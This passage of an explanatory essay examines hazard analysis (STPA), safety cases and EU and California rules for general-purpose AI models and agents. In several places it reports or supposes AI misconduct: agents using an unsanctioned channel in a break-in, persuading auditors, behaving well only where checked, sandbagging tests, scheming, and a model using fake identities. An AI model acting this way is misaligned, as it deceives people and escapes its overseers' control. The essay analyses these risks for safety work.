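| The agent does not give the command | A genuine invoice goes unpaid, and the supplier stops deliveries |
| The agent gives the command | The agent pays an invoice whose account number comes only from an email |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent pays before the manager has answered its request for approval |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | A monthly payment continues after the contract has ended |

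The unpaid invoice leads to a loss other than fraud, so the analyst would have to add that loss to the list. As Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) explain in *From Silos to Systems*, a full description of an unsafe command includes the controller, the command, the way in which it is unsafe, the conditions and the resulting hazard. The second row would become: "The agent orders a payment when no employee has verified the account, which commits the company to paying an unverified account."

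The fourth step is to work out why this might happen. The agent's process model may list a new account as verified because an email described it that way. The approval software may approve requests automatically when the manager is away. Or the manager may have 400 requests to clear by Friday and approve them all without looking. The analyst then writes requirements that address these causes. For example, the payment software could reject any account missing from a list that only employees can edit.

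That requirement would protect the company whichever model it used, as long as the model could not get around the software. But a model that was good at breaking into computers might edit the list itself, using a connection the analyst had never drawn. This is plausible because OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. STPA can handle such a connection if the analyst thinks of it, which requires some knowledge of the model's latent capabilities. If the company used the same model to order medicines, hardly any of the rest of the analysis would carry over, because the losses, commands and feedback would all be different.

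### Where analysts have drawn the boundary

Published analyses of AI products have dealt with the lack of a fixed use in several ways. Rismani and colleagues narrowed the use. They applied STPA to three products. Two had fixed uses, one warning doctors of sepsis in premature babies and the other adjusting insulin doses for people with diabetes. They studied the third, an image generator that could draw almost anything, as a tool for artists making storyboards for videos.

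In each case, the analysts drew their boundaries around stages of development and use instead of around the model. Developers had chosen the data and the model's design, but had much less control over what it learned. For the image generator, a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard, so the analysts drew it around making and sharing one specific output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, people could control the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish.

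Some of their findings support the system-safety claim well. The sepsis program could pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a baby's death if a doctor misread its warning. If the hospital required doctors to follow the warnings, the program would in effect become a controller without any change to its code. They also found that losses can occur when developers retrain a model, or people find new uses for it, faster than anyone updates the safeguards. They say traditional STPA does not usually consider these causes.

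Because the boundary is narrow, an analysis of storyboards is of little use for assessing what happens when somebody uses the same image generator to fake a photograph of a politician. The analysis treats a general-purpose model as though it had one purpose, which is reasonable for a company selling storyboard software but not for the company that trained the model. None of the three cases involved an agent, and the authors acknowledge that analysts with different values might reach different results.

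OpenAI had earlier tried a much wider boundary, as Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. They analysed Codex, a model that wrote code, and defined the system as the service through which users could send it requests. They considered only uses in which the model generated something, excluding tasks such as classification. Because Codex had no settled use from which to derive hazards, they tested its capabilities first. They admit that this order "may seem counter-intuitive", but argue that a risk assessment always assumes some knowledge of what a system can do, and nobody yet had that knowledge about Codex.

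In the tests, Codex was fairly good at writing single functions but struggled when a task involved relationships among four or more variables. It produced no correct solutions to problems in which several processes had to run at once without interfering. Khlaaf and her colleagues used these results to rate each hazard from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) for severity, and from A (frequent) to E (improbable) for probability. They rated code that reproduced social biases as 2B, which was unacceptable under their scheme without further controls. They gave 1E to the possibility that malicious people would use Codex to build weapons or aerospace systems. This would be catastrophic but was improbable, because Codex could manage only narrow, tightly specified tasks. Under the scheme, managers could accept a 1E hazard after reviewing it.

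That rating depended mainly on the model. If OpenAI had put a much better model behind the same service, the probability could have risen from E to C without any change to the users or the safeguards. A rating of 1C meant that the company should stop operations immediately. Khlaaf and colleagues wrote that the risk might grow as the model advanced, and they recommended testing its capabilities continuously. Khlaaf has since argued that general-purpose models lack an operational design domain, but this analysis shows that evidence about a model can change a hazard's rating even before anyone specifies such a domain.

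When the model is an agent, the analysis also covers the organisation that uses it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) considers an imaginary AI company that uses an agent for research and worries that the agent will leak secret code. The paper treats the whole company as the system, including its staff and safeguards, and only the internet is outside it. The analysis lists 18 hazards and follows one through all four steps of STPA.

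Many of the causes that Mylius found have little to do with the model's code. Security staff might notice an attempted theft but delay the shutdown because managers want to finish a project. A bug might stop the company from properly clearing the agent's memory, with no check in place to catch the failure. The agent might also persuade a human auditor to approve malicious work. This can happen only if the agent has a way to influence the auditor and the auditor is open to persuasion, so the company could reduce the danger by changing either condition.

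Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because Mylius compared STPA with a published sketch of a safety argument that was never meant to be exhaustive. The analysis also took the threat it examined from that sketch and covered only the period after deployment. It therefore shows that STPA can explain how an agent might steal code, but not that an analyst using STPA would have thought of theft. A trial inside an AI company, which Mylius recommends, would be a better test.

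*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, December 2025) starts from a simple pattern in which a human controls a process that contains an AI model. It lists ways the human could lose control during normal operation in a table, so that other analysts could look up causes for any product that fits the pattern. The paper tries out the table on an imagined intelligence agency whose AI agent reads chat messages and flags possible bomb plots. In this example, the loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded place, and the hazard is an unidentified bomb threat.

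The table helped them find some easily overlooked causes. The agent might work out which of its decisions the staff will check, and behave well only in those. Or it might learn better signs of a plot than the keywords its controllers had chosen. A controller who noticed that it was ignoring the keywords might then "correct" it and make the system less safe.

The table's headings label the losses and hazards as specific to the context, and the AI characteristics that underlie them, such as agency and situational awareness, as generic. An analyst who moved from bomb plots to another use would have to rewrite the losses and hazards but could start from the same list of characteristics. This bears on where danger lies, because it shows that even an analysis in Leveson's tradition can list a component's traits in a separate column.

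The simple pattern used by Barrett and colleagues excludes managers and regulators, malicious humans, interactions between several agents, and systems that improve themselves. Their study would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

Some hazards barely depend on the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that help people analyse hazards. Its examples include a request to the model that nobody records, and a report that the tool emails out with unresolved errors. A better model might make fewer errors, but it would not stop the tool from sending reports too early.

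### The argument that a model cannot do it

A hazard analysis lists what might go wrong, but a developer that wants to release a model also needs a reason to think the risk is acceptable. In several industries, engineers give that reason in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. This definition seems to rule out a safety case for a model with no given use.

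Some AI developers and researchers have tried to get around this with an "inability" argument, which holds that a model cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting. If it works, the developer does not need to know which setting a customer will choose. In the notation used earlier, let *X* be the set of realistic settings, and let *p*(0, *x*) be the probability of a catastrophe in setting *x* without the model. The claim is that

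*p*(*c*, *x*) − *p*(0, *x*) ≤ *ε* for every *x* in *X*,

where *ε* is some very small number.

System safety can accept a claim of this form because the claim covers every context in *X* rather than ignoring context. Engineers can likewise claim that a toy car's motor is too weak to break a child's finger, whichever toy it goes into. Leveson could still say that the motor is not "safe", since a child might choke on it. Similarly, a model too weak to plan a terrorist attack can still give a patient the wrong dose. Barrett and colleagues list overestimating a model as one way to lose control, because people may rely on it for work it cannot do. A model's inability therefore rules out some contributions to a loss but can make others more likely.

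The evidence is a bigger problem than the logic. To be 95 per cent confident that a model will help with an attack in fewer than one in a million uses, a tester would need about three million independent tests, all representative of real use, in which the model never helped. No developer has a representative sample of future uses, so the argument has to depend on some general reason why the model would fail to help with an attack however it was used.

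*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* doubts that such an argument can be strong unless people can fully inspect and understand the model, which it considers unrealistic even for simple general-purpose models. That standard seems too strict for weak models. Codex could not keep track of four related variables, so nobody needed to inspect its weights to conclude that it would not design a missile's control system. The conclusion was reasonable because Codex's abilities fell far short of what the harm required. As models improve, this gap narrows and the argument needs much finer measurements.

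Google DeepMind made the argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines it. The case concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In outline:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
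2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

The argument is valid, and the reviewers praise it for being clear and avoiding the harder task of proving that the model's goals are good. The second premise is about the model, and DeepMind supports it with tests on substitute tasks. But the first premise is partly about the context, because how much stealth a model needs depends on how closely people are watching. At a small firm where nobody reads the code an agent writes, the agent might need little stealth. DeepMind supports the first premise with published research and its own analysis of possible threats, so the conclusion is only as general as the settings that analysis covered.

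### Whether the strongest models can still use it

The inability argument no longer holds for cyberattacks by the strongest models. It makes a claim about every realistic setting, so one success is enough to refute it, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network. That network had no active defenders, but some real networks are poorly defended too. A developer who objects that the model's safeguards were off is no longer arguing about what the model is unable to do. For biological weapons, developers could not establish inability for several 2025 models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

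A model can still lack other dangerous abilities, so a developer may be able to make the argument for one kind of harm even if it no longer can for another. The tests must show that the model lacks the ability and isn't just failing to display it. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Customers may also get the model to do more than the developer could, by giving it better tools or training it further.

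The York engineers describe three other arguments researchers have proposed for the safety of models that could cause a catastrophe: that existing safeguards would prevent it ("control"), that the model reliably behaves as intended ("trustworthiness"), and that a credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe ("deference"). A control argument has to describe the safeguards, so it is an argument about a system. Trustworthiness is a claim about the model, but the experiments with Mythos 5 show how much a model's conduct can vary with its instructions. The York engineers are particularly sceptical of deference, because an adviser trained on the same data might have the same weaknesses. So as models become more capable, developers will find it harder to argue that the models are safe without describing where they will be used, at least until somebody can show that good behaviour holds across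 settings.

Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that developers start making their case too late. In published safety cases for advanced AI, they say, developers mostly argue after finishing a model that tests found nothing too dangerous. They contrast this with aviation, where people trust an aircraft because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not simply because it didn't crash in tests. They want a safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. It would cover, for example, whether the developer limited dangerous information in the training data.

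This is a good criticism, but part of the argument is still about the model, because decisions about training data shape the model wherever people use it. Feakins and colleagues also define a safety case as an argument about a given application in a given operating environment. Yet the top claim in their own example, that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, specifies neither an application nor an environment. When the possible harm is large enough, even critics from traditional safety engineering seem to want a claim that holds across uses.

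Lee and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the assumptions behind traditional safety cases. Engineers in aviation or nuclear power could rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it. They propose reusable templates and safety cases that people update as new test results and incident reports come in. That would help with a model that changes, but somebody still has to notice that a new capability matters in a particular hospital or factory.

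### A customer tries to use the developer's case

A company that builds on a model might hope to use the developer's safety case as a car maker uses a supplier's analysis of a motor. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried this with DeepMind's argument about scheming. They invented RobotCorp, a firm whose robots work beside people in car factories and laboratories, and which wanted Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software. The firm required a very low risk of physical injury and less than $10 million in damage from faulty code. A team of four spent 12 weeks on the trial, some acting as safety experts and others as decision-makers.

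The team seriously doubted that DeepMind's case was relevant to RobotCorp, and found objections to it that they could not answer. One mismatch is that the case is about deliberate, secret misconduct, but a robot can crush somebody's hand because of an honest mistake in its code, which requires no stealth.

The team could not justify the use RobotCorp first had in mind, so they limited the agent to product developers and widened the system to include the software development process, the way the firm learned from problems, and the robots' surroundings. This gave them more places to add controls. They also compared their plans with official guidance on employees who betray their employer, and were surprised by what they had left out, such as the possibility that the agent might influence staff or help an employee who already meant harm. Even then, they supported only a decision to invest in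 better controls and collect more evidence, and left the decision to deploy the agent for later.

The trial took place on paper, with no real robots and little evidence about how well the new controls would work. Still, Leveson would expect this result, since the argument about the component did not transfer and the team made progress by redesigning the system around it. But the team also wanted information about the component, in the form of safety cases for general-purpose models that customers could build on. They reported that the developers of the most advanced models do not currently provide these. A car maker that buys a motor under ISO 26262 receives a list of assumptions to check, whereas RobotCorp had to work out for itself which assumptions it was relying on.

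## Where laws and company frameworks place the hazard

A firm in RobotCorp's position might look to the law to learn which checks it can expect from a model's developer and which it must do itself. Lawmakers have had to divide this work before engineers agree about where hazards lie. The European Union regulates both the uses of AI and the most capable models. California regulates the companies that train such models, and those companies have also written rules for themselves. These texts mostly refer to "risk" rather than "hazard", so they are best compared by what must be true of a model, a product or a user before somebody has a duty.

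### Two kinds of rule in the EU AI Act

The AI Act applies its rules for "high-risk" systems based on how a system is used. They cover systems with certain listed purposes, such as remote biometric identification, and systems that serve as safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, makes the definition of "safety component" depend more on purpose. An AI system has a safety function if its provider, the company that supplies it, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count, even inside a regulated product, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The same code can fall under the rules in one product but not in another, as with NASA's category of hazardous software.

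The exception covers only failure and malfunction, but programs can also do damage while working as specified. For example, the office door program is a convenience feature, and it would open a train's doors between stations without malfunctioning. This gap is probably small, because most programs that can hurt people when they work correctly can also hurt them when they malfunction.

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the July changes did not defer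 them. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). At the end of 2026, the EU can therefore enforce its model rules but not most of its high-risk rules, because of delays rather than a decision that the danger comes from models.

### What "systemic risk" means

The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines this term and sets out the duties that depend on it. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and able to spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and their customers. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable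 harm to health, safety, security, rights or society.

Only the capability condition describes the model itself. Reach depends on how many people use the model, and the potential to spread depends on how many companies build on it. The worry about 1,000 hospitals sharing one piece of software was also about spread. The definition therefore makes capability necessary but not sufficient for a systemic risk.

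Even the condition about capabilities depends on something outside the model. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Read literally, this definition could stop covering a model when competitors release better models, even though its weights stay the same. That may be reasonable for hacking, since defenders can repair flaws, but it makes less sense for poisons and pathogens.

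Under the EU AI Act, regulators also use a simpler test, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. The developer can contest this. According to the Act, such thresholds should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Training compute is convenient because a developer knows it before anybody has used the model, but the developer can't tell from it where people will use the model.

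Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model (including by attacking it), protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. A developer has this duty because of the model it made, but the duty also covers what other people do with that model.

### How the Code of Practice treats context

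Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with these rules. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text. The safety chapter applies only to models, but developers who sign it accept that their assessments should include the software around a model and the computing power available to it, where these are reasonably foreseeable.

The Code's list of possible sources of risk resembles the scheme that Bengio and colleagues used for loss of control. It includes capabilities, such as hacking; propensities, such as hallucination; and affordances and features of the context, such as access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and the balance between attackers and defenders. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as broader than existing company practice.

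Context matters less when the developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, the Code requires developers to define tiers by the model's capabilities, and they may add propensities or risk estimates. An agent's access to a company's bank account could therefore appear in the list of risk sources but not in the definition of any tier. Besides the tiers, the developer must consider the rest of its analysis and leave a safety margin.

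The Code also requires the developer to write a report before release, similar to the list of assumptions that a car maker receives with a motor. The report must explain the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into products, and describe foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public sees a summary only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies that build on the model get separate documentation of its capabilities and limitations, and the developer should normally answer requests for more information within 14 days. RobotCorp would know more than it did in the trial, but it might still not see the assumptions behind the developer's safety argument.

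### Intimate images: one ban, two tests

A law can divide a duty without specifying where the hazard is. For example, since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited certain AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Narayanan and Kapoor withdrew images made without consent from their list of exceptions.

The European Union has set different tests for providers and for deployers, the organisations that use a system. A provider breaks the rule if it supplies a system intended to make such images. It also does so if the system's design, training or capabilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the rule only if it uses a system to make such images on purpose, so producing one accidentally is not a breach.

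The amending law states that the ban should not stop developers from building systems that technically can generate images. A provider commits an offence by supplying that ability without adequate safeguards, which may be inside the model, like refusal training, or outside it, like filters and abuse detection. The law leaves open whether the model is hazardous by itself. Authorities and courts must decide what counts as "adequate", and they have had hardly any time to do so.

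### California: the developer's risk and the model's conduct

California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the successor to a stricter bill the governor had vetoed. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls the new law's approach "very light-touch" because it relies mainly on transparency.

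The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Those activities include developing, storing and using the model as well as deploying it. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

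- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition combines a company's activities with a model's behavior. It leaves out almost everything between them, such as the hospital or bank that connected the model to its equipment. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, but "materially" is hard to apply when a loss had more than one necessary cause, as the loss of Ariane 5 did.

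Another exclusion applies when a model's information is also publicly available in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". This wording deals well with a problem about marginal risk, because a developer cannot excuse dangerous instructions by pointing out that a competitor's model already gives them.

SB 53 also requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Three involve actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to elicit it does not count. The fourth kind comes closest to a hazard in Leveson's sense, because the developer must report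 a dangerous state before any loss occurs.

Whether a deception fits the fourth category depends on who is deceived. In July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake identities against the maintainer of an outside project, so its conduct would not fit the category even if it had happened during a customer's work. The boundary seems to protect developers' control over their models more than it protects strangers who encounter them. Singhal objects that the definition also leaves out whoever prompted or configured the model.

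The law does, however, recognize that losses can start with a developer's internal use of its models, as Korzekwa recommended. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must normally send the state a quarterly summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

### Liability for a defective component

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive concerns compensation after damage has occurred. Singhal notes that it treats AI systems as products and their providers as manufacturers. Member states must write the new rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and the rules cover products that reach the market after that date.

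Under the directive, software is a product whether or not it comes inside a machine. If a defective component makes a larger product defective, an injured person can claim against the makers of both, provided the product's manufacturer approved the component's inclusion. This matters for the system-safety claim because a court may have to decide whether a component was defective. A general-purpose model in a robot could plausibly be such a component.

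The maker of a defective component can escape liability by proving that the product's defect came from its design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. If RobotCorp let a model control a robot arm without a force limit, the model's developer could argue that the robot's design caused the defect. That defence would be weaker if the model had exceeded a limit RobotCorp provided. Courts would need much the same evidence as safety engineers, including what the developer had said the model could do.

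Whether a product is defective depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. This is difficult to determine for a general-purpose model because nobody has written down what it is for. A developer's marketing may matter as much as its technical documents.

### Company thresholds

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. The companies usually define a level of dangerous capability, test whether a model has reached it, and apply specified safeguards if it has. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

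Singhal quotes three frameworks that also cover a model's possible resistance to human control:

- OpenAI studies a model's "ability and propensity" to undermine its safeguards, so it considers tendencies as well as skills.
- Google DeepMind addresses models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down.
- Anthropic recommends that, for systems with a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, the industry should require a strong argument that they will not carry out catastrophic sabotage.

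OpenAI's framework treats self-replication as a concern whether a model acts "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". Singhal objects that this obscures the person who gives the instruction. That is a fair criticism of an incident report, because investigators need to know who gave the order, but it is less persuasive about a threshold that applies before release, when no customer has yet given the model an instruction.

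The thresholds are set on the model's capabilities, but many of the safeguards, such as monitoring, restricted access and protection against theft, are outside the model. A company can therefore use those capabilities as a warning without claiming that the hazard is entirely in the model. The warning is crude, though, because a capability threshold doesn't depend on the product the model is used in.

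| Rules | What brings the duty about | Who has the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | A system's purpose, or its safety role in a product | Providers and deployers of the system | Mostly apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU systemic-risk rules | A model's capabilities, presumed from training compute | The model's provider | Enforceable since August 2026 |
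| EU ban on certain sexual images | Intended or foreseeable outputs for providers, purpose for deployers | Both | Applies since 2 December |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute and, for many duties, revenue | The model's developer | Applies since January 2026 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect that causes damage | Makers of products and defective components, among others | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December |
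| Company frameworks | Tested capabilities | The model's developer | Voluntary in most places |

### Who has to act

The main practical argument for locating hazards in systems is that it gives duties to everyone who can prevent a loss. Suppose a company builds a dosing tool for hospitals on somebody else's model. Under the EU's high-risk rules, a hospital will have to use the tool as instructed and assign people with the necessary competence and authority to oversee it. The tool's maker and the model's supplier will have to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier provides. This makes sense because it draws on the hospital's knowledge of its wards and the supplier's knowledge of the model.

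But when several companies share a duty, each can blame another. If a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, it takes over the provider's duties for that system. The original provider must then help, for example by disclosing the system's known limitations and failures, unless it has clearly specified that the system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A provider could therefore avoid a good deal of work by adding one sentence to its terms. The exemption does not appear to cancel a model supplier's separate duty to make a written agreement, but a small toolmaker may have little power to negotiate its contents.

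The person at the end of the chain may also get more blame than they deserve. Singhal cites Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who bears responsibility for an automated system they could barely control. A nurse who must check a chatbot's advice without enough time or information is in that position.

Rules about models make it much clearer who has to act. A regulator can find the few companies that train the most advanced models more easily than the many businesses that use them. Only the developer can retrain a model or decide not to release it, and a small business such as a florist cannot reasonably test a chatbot for hacking ability.

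The disadvantage is that deployers may assume that the developer has dealt with safety. SB 53 does not require a hospital to check a model's advice. If a model's mistakes killed one patient in each of 60 hospitals on different days, the deaths would exceed the law's threshold of 50 but would probably not count as a single incident. Wrong doses would not normally fit the law's list of dangerous conduct either. They would not easily count as a systemic risk in the EU, since they come from a lack of skill and are hardly specific to high-impact capabilities. The EU's high-risk rules fit this case much better, but they do not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Older laws on medical devices apply in the meantime.

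Rules about uses have the opposite weakness. A florist's chatbot is not a high-risk use, so these rules would do little about a customer who asked it how to make a pathogen. This is a good reason to have both kinds of rule, whoever is right about the nature of hazards. O'Keefe argued that the best place to intervene varies by risk, and the best person to make responsible probably does too.

Even when developers have a clear duty to report incidents, they may depend on other people to learn of them. Zacherl's copy of the Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to which a model contributed, directly or indirectly. After learning of its model's involvement, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. But if a patient dies after a nurse follows the model's advice, the developer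 may never learn of it. The Code directs developers to make it easier for customers and users to report such incidents to them, but it cannot oblige a hospital to do so.
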